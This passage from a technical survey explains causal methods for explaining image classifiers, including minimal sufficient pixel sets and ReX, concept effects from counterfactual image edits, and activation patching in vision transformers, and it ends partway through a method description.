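In the two-layer model, switching one pixel off does not change the others. Chockler and Halpern write that this assumption "in general, is not true in practice". For example, if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, a group below it should show an eye. They adopt the assumption because it makes explanations much easier to find.

The 2026 paper argues that the assumption is accurate because changing some pixels in a classifier's input leaves the others unchanged. If a pedestrian walks in front of a bus, the pixels that still show the bus keep their values. Ear pixels and eye pixels are strongly correlated because a cat produced both, but overwriting the ear pixels in an image file doesn't change the eye pixels.

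The conflict mostly disappears once we separate causes of the label in the world from causes of the model's output. The 2026 defence is right about explanations of the classifier's output. It does not show that the classifier behaves normally when masking has broken the usual correlations, but that is a separate problem.

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts, such as "has wheels", and then computes the class from these. Chockler and colleagues warn that independence may not hold for such models, or for others that are claimed to learn causes, and that explanations may then be inaccurate. They give no example. The pixels of an image are as easy to overwrite for this kind of network as for any other, so the problem presumably starts with the concepts, since switching "has wheels" off while leaving "has tyres" on describes an object that hardly exists.

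### A bus in four tiles

Suppose a photograph is cut into four tiles, A, B, C and D, and the classifier outputs "bus" if A is visible or if C and D both are. A might show the rear wheel, and C and D might each show half of the front.

The minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {C, D}. The set {A, B} is also sufficient, but it isn't minimal because A is sufficient without B. The *responsibility* of a tile is one divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it, or zero if no such set exists. The table compares each tile's responsibility with its Shapley value from the previous section and with the result of hiding one tile at a time.

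| Tile | Responsibility | Shapley value | Effect of hiding only this tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 | none |
| B | 0 | 0 | none |
| C | 1/2 | 1/6 | none |
| D | 1/2 | 1/6 | none |

The but-for test, applied by hiding one tile at a time, wrongly implies that no part of the picture matters. Hiding any single tile leaves either A or the pair {C, D} visible, and either is enough to produce the same prediction.

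Ignoring B, the tiles can be revealed in six orders. A turns the output into "bus" in four of them, and C and D in one each, so their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. This ranking is sensible, but a user can't tell from it that C and D only work together. A classifier whose bus score was 2/3 for A plus 1/6 each for C and D would have the same Shapley values, even though C would contribute without D.

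In this case, the two minimal sufficient sets describe the classifier's rule completely, and anyone can check them by masking the photograph. They are also the most useful answer for finding a shortcut. If tile A contained a bus stop and no part of the bus, the set {A} would prove that the classifier can output "bus" when no bus is visible.

Responsibility keeps only part of the causal explanation, which is the set of tiles. A value of 1/2 shows that a tile needs one partner, but not which one. In a photograph with more tiles, C might pair with E, and D with F, and C and D would both still score 1/2. A responsibility map is therefore an attribution map and loses information as other attribution maps do.

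The example is the Boolean formula "A or (C and D)". *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches* (2025) tests explanation tools on classifiers of this kind because their exact answers can serve as ground truth.

### Two ways to count responsibility

An older definition of responsibility gives different numbers for the same tiles. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) explains it with a *contingency set* $\Gamma$, a set of other changes that do not change the output on their own but allow the change of interest to do so. Responsibility is $1/(1+|\Gamma|)$, where $\Gamma$ is the smallest such set.

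If we hide C in the full photograph, the class is still "bus". Hiding A as well changes the class, so A has a contingency set of size one and a responsibility of 1/2. C and D also get 1/2, because each matters once A is hidden, and B still gets 0. A no longer ranks above C and D because this version counts the other tiles that must be hidden along with a tile to change the prediction, whereas the table counts the other tiles that must be shown along with it to produce the prediction.

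Chockler and colleagues' definition and their printed algorithm disagree. The definition counts the visible tiles in a sufficient set, as in the table. The algorithm looks for altered photographs in which the tile is visible, the class is unchanged, and hiding the tile would change the class. It then takes the smallest number $k$ of *masked* tiles among these photographs and returns $1/(k+1)$. For tile A, the one with the fewest masked tiles hides only C, so $k = 1$ and A gets 1/2, the same as C and D. Elsewhere, the paper gives responsibility 1 to a tile that is sufficient alone and 0.5 to each of two tiles that are sufficient only together, which fits the definition.

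### Why exact answers are out of reach

Checking that a set is sufficient takes one run of the classifier. Checking that it is minimal is much harder, because any of its subsets might also be sufficient. The pixels in a 224 by 224 image have $2^{50{,}176}$ subsets, a number with more than 15,000 digits.

A classifier is *monotonic* if revealing more of a photograph never loses the class. Image classifiers are not monotonic, as *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows with a photograph of a ladybug. A small set of its pixels is enough for "ladybug", but adding a few more from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changes the class to "eft", a young newt. The whole photograph is classified as "ladybug" again. If image classifiers were monotonic, one could easily find a minimal sufficient set by starting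 with the full photograph, hiding each pixel in turn, and putting it back whenever the class changed. This would take 50,176 runs, one per pixel.

Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set of pixels is a minimal sufficient set is co-NP-complete. A smaller sufficient set within it is a short proof that the given set is not minimal, but no comparably short proof is known that a set is minimal.

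The argument links the problem to a famous hard one, deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Take a formula with one variable per pixel that is false when all its variables are true. Suppose a classifier outputs "bus" for the full photograph, and outputs it for a partly hidden one only if the pattern of visible pixels makes the formula true. The full photograph is then a minimal sufficient set exactly when no pattern makes the formula true. A fast general test for minimality would therefore give a fast solution to the logical problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

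Computing responsibility is also intractable. Bertossi notes that, under the older definition, this holds even when every feature is binary. These are worst-case results, and the problems could be easier for networks trained on photographs. But the ladybug example shows that the pixel-by-pixel method can't guarantee a minimal set for such networks.

### How ReX searches

ReX, the tool that Chockler and colleagues built, settles for an approximation. According to ReX's *Background information*, it began in 2020 as DeepCover, and a 2021 version called DC-Causal introduced causality. The current version works as follows:

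1. Cut the photograph at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible rectangles. There are 15 combinations that show something, and one of them is the full photograph, so 14 runs are enough. Work out each rectangle's responsibility from the results.
3. Choose a combination that kept the class and cut its rectangles into four again. If the class needs two rectangles together, keep one fully visible while cutting up the other, then swap. By default, ReX pursues only the smallest combination that kept the class.
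4. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility.
5. Spread each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels. Do all of this from 20 random starting cuts and average the results.
6. Rank the pixels by average responsibility. Starting from a fully masked image, reveal them in that order until the original class returns. The visible pixels are the explanation.

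The averaging is needed because one set of cuts can be uninformative. If the important object is in the centre and the cuts cross there, all four rectangles may come out equal.

In the paper's bus example, a person stands in front of the middle of the bus, and ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, still outputs "bus". A map made from one starting cut is crude. With more cuts, two peaks appear, one on each side of the person, and after 100 cuts the higher peak is at the rear tyre. A map made with 30 cuts yielded two explanations: the rear tyre, which was enough for the prediction by itself, and an area around the front tyre, which also needed a sliver of the rear one.

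The number of times ReX runs the classifier is at most proportional to $2^s n N$, where $s = 4$ is the number of rectangles per cut, $n$ the number of pixels and $N$ the number of starting cuts. For a 224 × 224 pixel image and 20 starting cuts, that product is about 16 million. In practice ReX needs far fewer runs and takes about 6 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card.

The search relies on the most important pixels lying inside the most important rectangles. This assumption could fail if a crucial pixel is surrounded by irrelevant ones. According to the paper, this can happen, especially in images manipulated to fool the classifier, but was not seen in practice.

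The result is always sufficient, because the last step checks it on the classifier itself, but it may not be minimal. If the ranking put C above A in the four-tile example, ReX would reveal C, then A, and return {C, A}, even though C is unnecessary. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to compare classifiers, therefore calls its sets approximately minimal. It also warns that the classifier's confidence in them can be very low.

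The shifted pixel encoding of Kindermans and colleagues is one of the tests that caused problems for attribution maps. Kelly and Chockler prove that causal explanations, such as those from ReX, stay the same under this shift if the masking value shifts too. Integrated Gradients also passes under that condition, so the result supports careful masking more than it supports causal explanations.

### Explaining that something is absent

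Some predictions don't suit this kind of search. Chockler and Halpern discuss a classifier that outputs "no tumour" for a brain scan. A tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so no pixel is more important than the others, and a method that reveals pixels in order of importance has no order to follow. If the classifier also outputs "no tumour" for a blank image, the only minimal sufficient set is the empty one, so the definition doesn't identify any pixels as the cause.

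Chockler and Halpern's remedy is to return to a collection of images instead of one blank background. Ideally, the images would come from patients whom doctors suspected of having a tumour, because in the general population almost any pixel is associated with "no tumour". An explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. If the minimum size of a tumour is known, a simpler option is a net of pixels that clearly aren't tumour, spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them. They wrote that no existing tool could produce explanations of absence. ReX's documentation now lists a 2025 paper on negative classifications in tumour diagnosis that uses ReX explanations in its algorithm.

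### Several explanations for one photograph

The four-tile photograph had two minimal sufficient sets, and real photographs often have several. Chockler and Halpern suggest that a cat might be recognisable from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. They argue that each of these should count as a full explanation. Under an earlier adaptation of Halpern's definition, by Mothilal and colleagues, only all the parts together would count. To show why that is odd, Chockler and Halpern describe an election with three voters in which one vote is enough to win. Any single vote for the winner explains the victory under Halpern's definition, whereas only the three votes together explain it under Mothilal and colleagues' adaptation.

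A single explanation can falsely reassure someone who is checking a classifier for shortcuts. A user who sees only the cat's ears would not find out that a watermark in the corner was also enough for the prediction. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) presents MultEX, a tool that searches for several explanations, and reports that it found more of them than the best existing tools across three models and three datasets. ReX's responsibility maps can also be used to find several explanations. The map of one starfish had four separate peaks, and each gave its own explanation.

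The number of explanations also depends on the type of network. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li divided images into a coarse grid, typically 7 by 7 patches, and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence on the full image. They used *beam search*, which builds many combinations in parallel and keeps the most promising at each stage. They then removed patches from each set, one at a time, and counted how many of the reduced sets still gave fairly high confidence.

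Traditional convolutional networks tended to need only one of several small sets of patches to make a prediction, much like the rule "A or (C and D)". For a picture of a harvester, three such sets each gave 116% to 135% of the confidence that the full image gave. Transformers, a newer kind of network that relates image patches to one another, mostly built up confidence from many patches, and losing one often lowered it only a little. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, did the same. Transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network behaved more like a convolutional network.

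The main reason was how the network rescales its internal signals, rather than whether it uses filters or attention (the mechanism by which transformers relate patches). Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, was associated with small alternative sets, while layer and group normalisation were associated with gradual accumulation. For a network that accumulates evidence, a minimal sufficient set depends heavily on what counts as sufficient. Very few patches may be enough to preserve the predicted class, even though dozens more add to the confidence.

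### Necessary and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler call a set of pixels *necessary* if hiding it, with the rest of the photograph visible, changes the predicted class. As before, no smaller part of the set may do the same. In the four-tile example, the necessary sets are {A, C} and {A, D}, because hiding A removes one route to "bus" and hiding either C or D removes the other. These sets are also the actual causes of the prediction under Halpern's definition, applied to the full photograph.

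A *complete set* is both sufficient and necessary, and no smaller part of it is both. The sets {A, C} and {A, D} are complete. Each is sufficient because A alone produces "bus", and each is necessary because hiding it changes the prediction. The set {C, D} is not complete, because hiding it leaves A, which still produces "bus".

For a monotonic classifier, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. If a sufficient set and a necessary set shared none, we could reveal all of the first while hiding all of the second, and the classifier would have to both predict the class and not predict it. Real image classifiers are not monotonic, so the pixels that can produce a class and the pixels whose removal destroys it may lie in different parts of the image, and finding both requires separate experiments.

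The class a model predicts after a complete set is hidden can be informative. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "colobus", a kind of monkey, but switched to "guenon", another monkey, without the pixels in the complete set. Kelly and Chockler conclude that it used the muzzle to distinguish the two. This explains why the classifier chose one class over a similar one, which many Grad-CAM maps explained poorly in the test by Williamson and colleagues. The new class can also be baffling. MobileNet, a small convolutional network, mistook one picture for an ox, then labelled it "moped" when the complete set was hidden.

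The definitions are already in use elsewhere. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) takes over both sufficient and complete sets.

### How much of the image restores the confidence?

A sufficient set of pixels only has to keep the predicted class, so the classifier may be barely confident in that class when given only those pixels. In Kelly and Chockler's example, ResNet50 recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6 from the full image, but with a confidence of 0.04 from a tiny sufficient set alone.

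To measure how much is missing, they added a confidence requirement to complete sets and tested ResNet50, MobileNet and the transformer Swin_t. The images were about 4,000 validation photographs from ImageNet and two other collections, PascalVOC and ECSSD. They set all hidden pixels to 0. For each photograph, they ranked the pixels by responsibility, then revealed them in that order on a blank image while hiding the same pixels in the original. They stopped when the network predicted the right class from the revealed pixels with at least the original confidence, and no longer predicted that class from the remaining pixels. They then added *adjustment pixels* until the confidence equalled the original to four decimal places.

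They did the same with pixel rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM. Averaged over networks and datasets, the sets had these sizes:

| Source of the ranking | Share of image that keeps the class | Share of image for a complete set at exactly the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | about 4% | about 53% |
| LIME | about 14% | about 54% |
| Grad-CAM | about 5% on ResNet50, 61% on Swin_t | about 59% |

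The rankings differ greatly in how many pixels they need to recover the class. ReX needed the fewest on average, as expected of a tool that searches for small sufficient sets. Most of its advantage disappears at full confidence, where the three averages are within six percentage points of each other. Set sizes also varied a lot between photographs, with standard deviations of 28% to 31% of the image for all three methods.

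So a picture of the 4% of pixels that keep the class "ladybug" doesn't show that the other 96% were irrelevant. They may have had a large effect on the confidence. But the 53% isn't the amount of evidence for the class either, because some of the pixels in these large sets are there to make the classifier less sure. In the washbasin photograph, the complete set had a confidence of 0.757 before adjustment, above the original 0.6. The adjustment pixels brought it back down, and the final set covered 82% of the image.

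## What is learned by changing an object or property instead of pixels?

A minimal sufficient pixel set shows which part of a photograph is enough for a class, but a person still has to work out which property of those pixels matters. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, met the same problem when they ran Grad-CAM on a classifier that sorts celebrity portraits into "young" and "old". The heat maps marked one man's chin and the area around one woman's eyes, where the classifier could have been responding to wrinkles, shadows or make-up. They then edited the man's portrait. The classifier still output "young" when they added glasses, but it output "old" when they made his hair grey.

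A *concept* is a property that a person can name and switch on or off, such as grey hair, glasses or grass. Switching one usually means altering thousands of pixels together, so researchers use a *generative model*, a neural network that produces or edits pictures. The result is a *counterfactual image*, in which one property differs and everything else is as it would be given that change.

### The average effect of grass

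The *concept effect* of a property $C$ is the average change in the classifier's output when someone switches the property on or off by intervention:

$$E[f \mid do(C=1)] - E[f \mid do(C=0)].$$

Yash Goyal and colleagues proposed this measure in 2019 as the "causal concept effect". For grass, it is the average cow score if every picture had grass, minus the average if none did. Suppose that a classifier gives these cow scores (the numbers are invented):

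| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| No cow | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Half the pictures have grass. Cows appear in 90% of the pictures with grass and in 10% of the others. Someone who only sorts the pictures into two piles and compares the average scores gets

$$(0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.40) - (0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.05) = 0.895 - 0.105 = 0.79.$$

Much of that difference comes from the cows, which are far more common in the first pile. To find the effect of the grass, put grass into every picture, then take it out of every picture, and leave the cows alone. Half of all the pictures contain a cow, so

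$$(0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.40) - (0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.05) = 0.675 - 0.325 = 0.35.$$

In practice, one edit per picture is enough, because each picture already shows one of the two states. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, add the property to the pictures without it ($\mathcal{X}_0$), remove it from those that have it ($\mathcal{X}_1$), and average the differences over all $n$ pictures:

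$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_0}\big[f(x^{+C}) - f(x)\big] + \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_1}\big[f(x) - f(x^{-C})\big]\Big).$$

Their results for another classifier of old and young faces show that a property can be strongly correlated with the output but have little effect on it. Of the properties they examined, a receding hairline was the most strongly associated with the output "old", yet its concept effect was only 2%. Glasses had a weaker association but the largest effect, 11.5%. Here $f$ was 1 for "old" and 0 for "young", so the 11.5% is the share of portraits whose prediction flipped in the expected direction when the glasses were edited (16%) minus the share that flipped in the opposite direction (4.5%).

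### The same classifier with a different effect

In the table, grass adds 0.35 to the score whether or not there is a cow. Now raise the score for a cow without grass from 0.60 to 0.80. Grass then adds 0.15 when there is a cow and 0.35 when there isn't. If cows appear in half the pictures, the concept effect is the average of the two, 0.25. On a farm where 90% of the pictures contain a cow, it is

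$$0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 0.35 = 0.17.$$

A concept effect depends on both the classifier and the pictures it is measured on, so it can change under distribution shift even if the classifier stays the same and every edit is perfect. Reporting the effect separately for pictures with and without cows helps, because the two values, 0.15 and 0.35, stay correct when only the proportion of pictures with cows changes.

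Bjøru and colleagues measured the *probability of sufficiency*, the chance that giving someone grey hair would change a classifier's prediction from "young" to "old", among people without grey hair whom it had called young. The probability was 31.8% overall, 58.0% for men and 18.1% for women. The test set had almost twice as many women as men in this group. With equal numbers, the overall figure for the same classifier would be about 38%.

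### Properties that change by degrees

Switching a property on and off also misses the effects of intermediate values. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, WACV 2026) gives the example of a young person whose hair goes from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might lean towards "old" when the hair is grey and return to "young" when it is white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only the first and last pictures would suggest that hair colour had no effect.

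They use an editing model that follows text instructions and has a setting for how closely to follow them. Raising this setting in equal steps gives a series of pictures $I_x$ in which the property grows stronger. Their score is the average steepness of the output $F$ over the $n$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big|\nabla_x F(I_x)\big|.$$

A score of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. Random fluctuations in the output also raise the score, so it is compared with the scores from 10,000 random reorderings of the outputs.

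The method was tested on three networks trained to distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary pictures, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. When the editing model darkened the fur of a light dog, both biased networks changed their predictions and the unbiased one did not. The scores for that dog were nearly the same, though, at 0.0110 and 0.0109 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. Average scores over the dark cats in the test set separated the networks more clearly, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one. A single picture may therefore be weak evidence of whether a network has a general bias.

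The score can also change during training. For one architecture, the effect of grey hair on a test portrait rose and fell even late in training, although the network classified the unedited portrait correctly throughout.

Penzel and Denzler compared how well their score and six attribution methods predicted whether an edit would change the class. For the two biased cat-and-dog networks, their score was right 84% and 82% of the time, compared with 68% and 67% for the best attribution method. On the unbiased network, all the methods were within two points of one another. The comparison heavily favors their score, because it is computed from the classifier's outputs on the edited pictures, which also determine whether the class changes. The attribution methods used only the difference between the maps before and after the edit. The result is a good argument for running the experiment instead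 of guessing its outcome from a heat map, but it doesn't show that the score predicts anything not already known from the experiment.

### What else should change with the property

If a person in a portrait were older, their hair would more likely be grey. An edit that adds wrinkles and leaves the hair brown answers a different question from one that lets the hair change too. Parafita and Vitrià made this the centre of their 2019 proposal, which works in five steps:

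1. Describe the portrait by a list of properties and a causal graph that connects them.
2. Infer from the portrait whatever the graph leaves to chance, such as a disposition to go grey early.
3. Set the chosen property to its new value by intervention.
4. Work out the new values of everything downstream of it, and generate pictures that match them but otherwise stay close to the original.
5. Run the classifier on these pictures and average the outputs.

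They contrasted this with another common use of "counterfactual", in which a program searches for any similar picture that gets a different class and a person then looks for what changed. Such a search can alter an irrelevant property along with the true cause, and the result doesn't show which of them changed the prediction. In 2019 the fourth step was still mostly a goal, and the image generators of the time did not meet the requirements that Parafita and Vitrià listed.

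Bjøru and colleagues used a version of all five steps. In one example, they made a young woman older. The classifier still output "young" if her hair colour stayed the same and she had no glasses, but it output "old" if ageing had changed her hair colour or given her glasses. After weighting these pictures by how likely each was, they found a 12.1% chance that being older would have changed the prediction. When they treated the properties as unrelated, the chance was 0%. For a large group of portraits, the two approaches differed much less, giving 97.2% and 96.6%.

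The 0% is a *direct effect*, which excludes any influence that passes through hair or glasses, and the 12.1% is a *total effect*, which includes it. Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect because it does not depend on how detailed the graph is. If the graph contained every visible sign of age, the direct effect of age would be zero for any classifier. That is a fair argument for questions about age, but a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on hair colour has a narrower question, which is answered by changing only the hair.

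### Somebody has to draw the graph

The calculation for grass assumed that the cows stay where they are. Suppose instead that the farmer drives the cows to wherever grass grows, and that this explains the whole correlation between grass and cows. Adding grass then brings cows too, so the total effect of grass on the score is 0.79, the same as the observed difference. The effect rises from 0.35 to 0.79 only because we added an arrow from grass to cows, while the classifier and the pictures stayed the same.

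Real graphs involve many such decisions. For the portraits, Bjøru and colleagues used an algorithm to find which properties were related and a large language model to set the direction of each arrow. The resulting graph has an arrow from gender to smiling, which they defend as shorthand for social expectations, though they concede that the correlation might come from how the photographs were selected. But they forced age and gender to be independent, although the data showed a correlation between them.

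*CHIME*, a 2022 method by Biswas, Corti and colleagues, relies on *causal discovery*, which tries to infer the graph from correlations in the data. They acknowledge that such algorithms may fail to find a unique graph or may leave the direction of an arrow undetermined.

Even a correct graph doesn't determine what would have happened to a particular person, because two models can share that graph and fit the same data but disagree about who would have gone grey. Bjøru and colleagues therefore calculate the range of answers that such models allow. The range was 12.1% to 13.8% for the woman made older, and 40.1% to 44.2% for the effect of make-up on a classifier of attractiveness. Both ranges are narrow, but the researchers warn that a range can stretch from 0 to 100% for rare cases. Two models that fit the data equally well could then give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty.

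GIFT and gradual interventions avoid the problem by not using a graph. They edit the named property and aim to leave the rest of the picture unchanged, which gives something close to a direct effect. This is the more sensible default for explaining a classifier because it needs no theory of farming or ageing, but it relies on the editing model to keep everything else fixed.

### When the edit goes wrong

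Editing models often change more than the user asked for. The one that Bjøru and colleagues used had learned age as either "young" or "old", so adding glasses to someone of about fifty who counted as young could also make that person look younger. An explanation might then attribute to the glasses a change that the altered age had caused. The edited pictures with grey hair were also visibly worse, presumably because the training data contained few grey-haired people. Bjøru and colleagues admit that this lower quality may have contributed to the switch to "old".

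They also warn about training the classifier and the editing model on the same pictures. If nearly all the pictures with grass also had a fence, the editing model might learn to draw the two together. The report would then list an effect of grass but not of the fence, even if the classifier relied only on the fence. A longer list of concepts reduces this risk if it includes "fence".

An edit can also change too little. Zablocki and colleagues trained classifiers to detect simple properties, such as "contains a purple object", in computer-generated scenes of blocks and balls. If a classifier had learned its rule and the editing worked perfectly, nearly every edit would flip the prediction and the concept effect would be close to 100%. For the 11 classifiers whose rule GIFT recovered, the measured effects ranged from 24% to 72%. The effect was lowest for "metal object", perhaps because the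 scenes contain several objects and the edit left another metal one in place. Measured effects can therefore rank candidate explanations, but a low effect doesn't prove that the classifier ignores a property.

Two studies of glasses in the same collection of celebrity portraits show why results from editing real photographs call for caution. In the GIFT study, adding or removing glasses flipped the classification of 16% of the portraits in the expected direction. Bjøru and colleagues found that adding glasses changed "young" to "old" only 0.2% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because only GIFT's includes removals and the classifiers were different networks. The editing models also differed, and nobody can tell from the published numbers how much of the gap that explains.

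These problems are worse with unfamiliar kinds of images. Zablocki and colleagues note that general-purpose models often struggle in specialised domains, so they adapted their editing model to the block scenes. After a distribution shift, the images may be as unfamiliar to the editing model as they are to the classifier, and either model could then be the cause of a strange output.

The simplest way to check an edited picture is to look at it. Penzel and Denzler point out that people can inspect an edited picture, unlike an edit to the inside of a network, and they publish examples of failed edits. Visual inspection will catch a cow that has lost a leg but may miss a slight change in texture that the classifier is sensitive to.

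Avoiding generative models where possible is a stronger reply. In a second experiment, Penzel and Denzler studied the coloured patches in some photographs of harmless moles, which a classifier can learn to treat as a sign of health. They blended cut-outs of these patches into photographs of melanomas at increasing opacity. In each of four architectures, the version trained on biased data scored at least eight times as high as the unbiased version.

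In their last experiment, they put toy animals on a turntable and photographed them from all sides. The classifier, CLIP, measures how well a picture matches a text description. The photos matched the correct animal's description best in side view and worst from the front or back. They used no editing model, and the object was the same toy throughout. However, few properties are as easy to change by hand as the angle of a toy.

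### Building a counterfactual from the classifier's own evidence

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026) takes the objection to generative models furthest. If one neural network produces the explanation of another, a user can't easily separate what the classifier responds to from what the generator likes to draw. The method therefore uses only the classifier, a stock of images and the pixel sets that ReX finds. To change a brain scan from "healthy" to "tumour", it proceeds as follows:

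1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labels "tumour", and look up the pixel set that ReX found for it.
2. List the brightness values in that set.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the centre of the other scan's pixel set or wherever a clinician chooses.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. If the class stays the same, take larger steps, and after that try a larger rectangle.
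6. Once the class changes, smooth the outline of the edited area.

The experiments covered 560 brain scans and 277 skin photographs that two existing classifiers had labelled negative, some of them wrongly. An attempt succeeded if it changed the predicted class and kept the image within a set distance of the original. One of the distance measures was designed to match human judgements of similarity. On that measure, the version with complete pixel sets succeeded on 85% of the brain scans at a distance of 0.25 and 67% of the skin photographs at 0.48. It did better than two generative methods at these distances. The generative methods succeeded more often on the skin photographs when larger changes were allowed, but they altered the original image substantially.

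One of the generative methods also produced outputs that were much more alike than the original images. This suggests that it applied the same change to every image because that change worked on the classifier, which supports the worry about explaining one network with another.

The drawback is that the edit no longer corresponds to a property anyone can name. It shifts the brightness of a patch, which need not resemble a tumour. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) argued in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* that a change is only meaningful if the result could naturally occur in the data. For example, it doesn't help a loan applicant to hear that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. The 2026 method rests on the opposite view, that realism can hide the evidence a classifier uses and that an auditor should want to know if a tiny, medically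 meaningless change makes the classifier output "tumour".

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. An unrealistic edit can show how close a scan is to the border between two classes, but learning how the classifier would respond to a small tumour requires a realistic image of one. The 2026 method also depends on having varied positive images to draw on, and its usefulness to clinicians is still untested.

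### Concepts that nobody thought to test

A concept effect can be measured only for a concept that somebody has chosen. If the developers of a cow classifier test only grass, sky and fences, they won't discover that it relies on one farm's yellow ear tags. Penzel and Denzler list this as a limitation of their method, which needs a property to start from.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tried to do without a list. They trained a generative model $g$ that builds pictures from a few independent numerical factors, and divided the factors into a group $\alpha$ that should influence the classifier's output $Y$ and a group $\beta$ that need not. Training maximises

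$$I(\alpha; Y) + \lambda\, D\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\, p(X)\big).$$

The first term measures how much information the factors in $\alpha$ carry about the output. The second rewards generated pictures for resembling the real ones, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The method needs neither labelled concepts nor a known causal graph of the world. But the factors are unnamed, so a user has to vary one, watch how the picture changes and decide what the factor stands for.

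CHIME computed attribution maps, asked crowd workers what they saw in the highlighted patches, and then estimated the effects of the concepts they named. The maps make the workers' task easier, but workers are unlikely to name a concept that the maps don't highlight.

GIFT automates the search in four stages. First, it makes many small image edits that flip the classifier's prediction, without specifying which property to change. Next, a model that handles both images and text describes the difference between each original and its edited copy. A language model then reads all the descriptions and proposes general rules, such as "a red object means class 1". Either of these language-based steps could have invented something, so GIFT finally tests the rules. It checks whether the property in each rule correlates with the classifier's output, then measures the concept effect of the properties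 that pass.

The hardest test used photographs from a car's front camera. In an earlier study, researchers including two of GIFT's authors had deliberately trained a classifier to output "cannot turn right" whenever there were vehicles in the left lane, which should be irrelevant. People who studied the photographs and predictions did not find the bias, and neither did methods that asked a language model to guess likely biases. Of the people shown flipped pictures, 65% found it. GIFT ranked "dense traffic in left lane" second, with an effect of 45%, behind "dense traffic" with 51%. A reader still had to recognise that the second rule was the suspicious one. The 51% may also partly reflect the bias, since dense traffic usually includes cars in the left lane.

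The method can still miss a property at any stage, for example if the first stage never produces a picture in which the property changes, or if the second doesn't mention it. In the one failure on the block scenes, the true rule was "red metal object", but the language model proposed only "red object" and "metal object", which had effects of 43% and 12%. When Zablocki and colleagues combined the two by hand, the effect rose to 62%.

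The check for correlation can also discard a real cause, because a property that rarely appears in the pictures does little to predict the output overall, even if the classifier responds to it every time. The check could easily miss a feature that is rare in the test pictures but common at the next farm.

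## What do interventions inside the network add?

Changing a picture shows what a prediction depends on, but not how the network computes it. If replacing the grass lowers the cow score, the network may contain a filter that responds to grass, or it may respond to hooves only when they stand on something green. An intervention inside the network changes the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce while processing the picture, and leaves the picture unchanged.

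The simplest version switches off a filter by setting its whole feature map to zero. Suppose that a cow score is $2h + g$, where $h$ and $g$ are the responses of a horn filter and a grass filter (an invented example). With $h = 3$ and $g = 2$ the score is 8, and switching off the grass filter lowers it to 6. Hiding the grass pixels is a different experiment. It changes every filter that responded to that part of the picture, and the edge of the hidden area may trigger others. Switching off one filter leaves the rest of its layer untouched, and nobody has to choose a colour to paint over the grass. (Zero is still a masking value, just a less visible one.)

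Intervening inside the network makes the explanation harder to understand. "Filter 212 added 2 to the cow score" means little until someone finds out what filter 212 responds to. Kim, Kim and colleagues approached this problem with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express activations as more interpretable features. In vision transformers, they analysed about 6,600 such features, ranging from simple patterns to whole objects.

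### Copying activations from one image into another

*Activation patching* runs the network on two images and copies some activations from the first run (the source) into the second (the target). If $h_l(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $l$ for image $x$, and $S$ for the chosen positions, the patched run uses

$$h_l^{*}[S] = h_l(x_{\text{source}})[S], \qquad h_l^{*}[\text{elsewhere}] = h_l(x_{\text{target}})[\text{elsewhere}],$$

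and the later layers carry on from there. If the prediction moves towards that of the source image, the copied activations carried something the prediction depends on.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example that masking could not reproduce. A vision transformer trained to count objects outputs 2 for an image of a small square and a rectangle, and 1 for the same image without the rectangle. The experimenters ran the model on both images and copied the activations at the square's position from the one-object run into the two-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the count from 2 to 1. The square is in both images, so swapping its pixels would have changed nothing. By the middle of the network, its position also held information about whether there was a second object.

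This happens because a vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the image and, at every layer, mixes in information from other patches. An activation at the cow's head therefore also contains information from other parts of the image.

### An attribution map made by patching

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, turn this mixing to their advantage. Their method, CAAP, produces an attribution map for a vision transformer as follows:

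1. Run the network on the photograph and on a blank white image, and store all activations.
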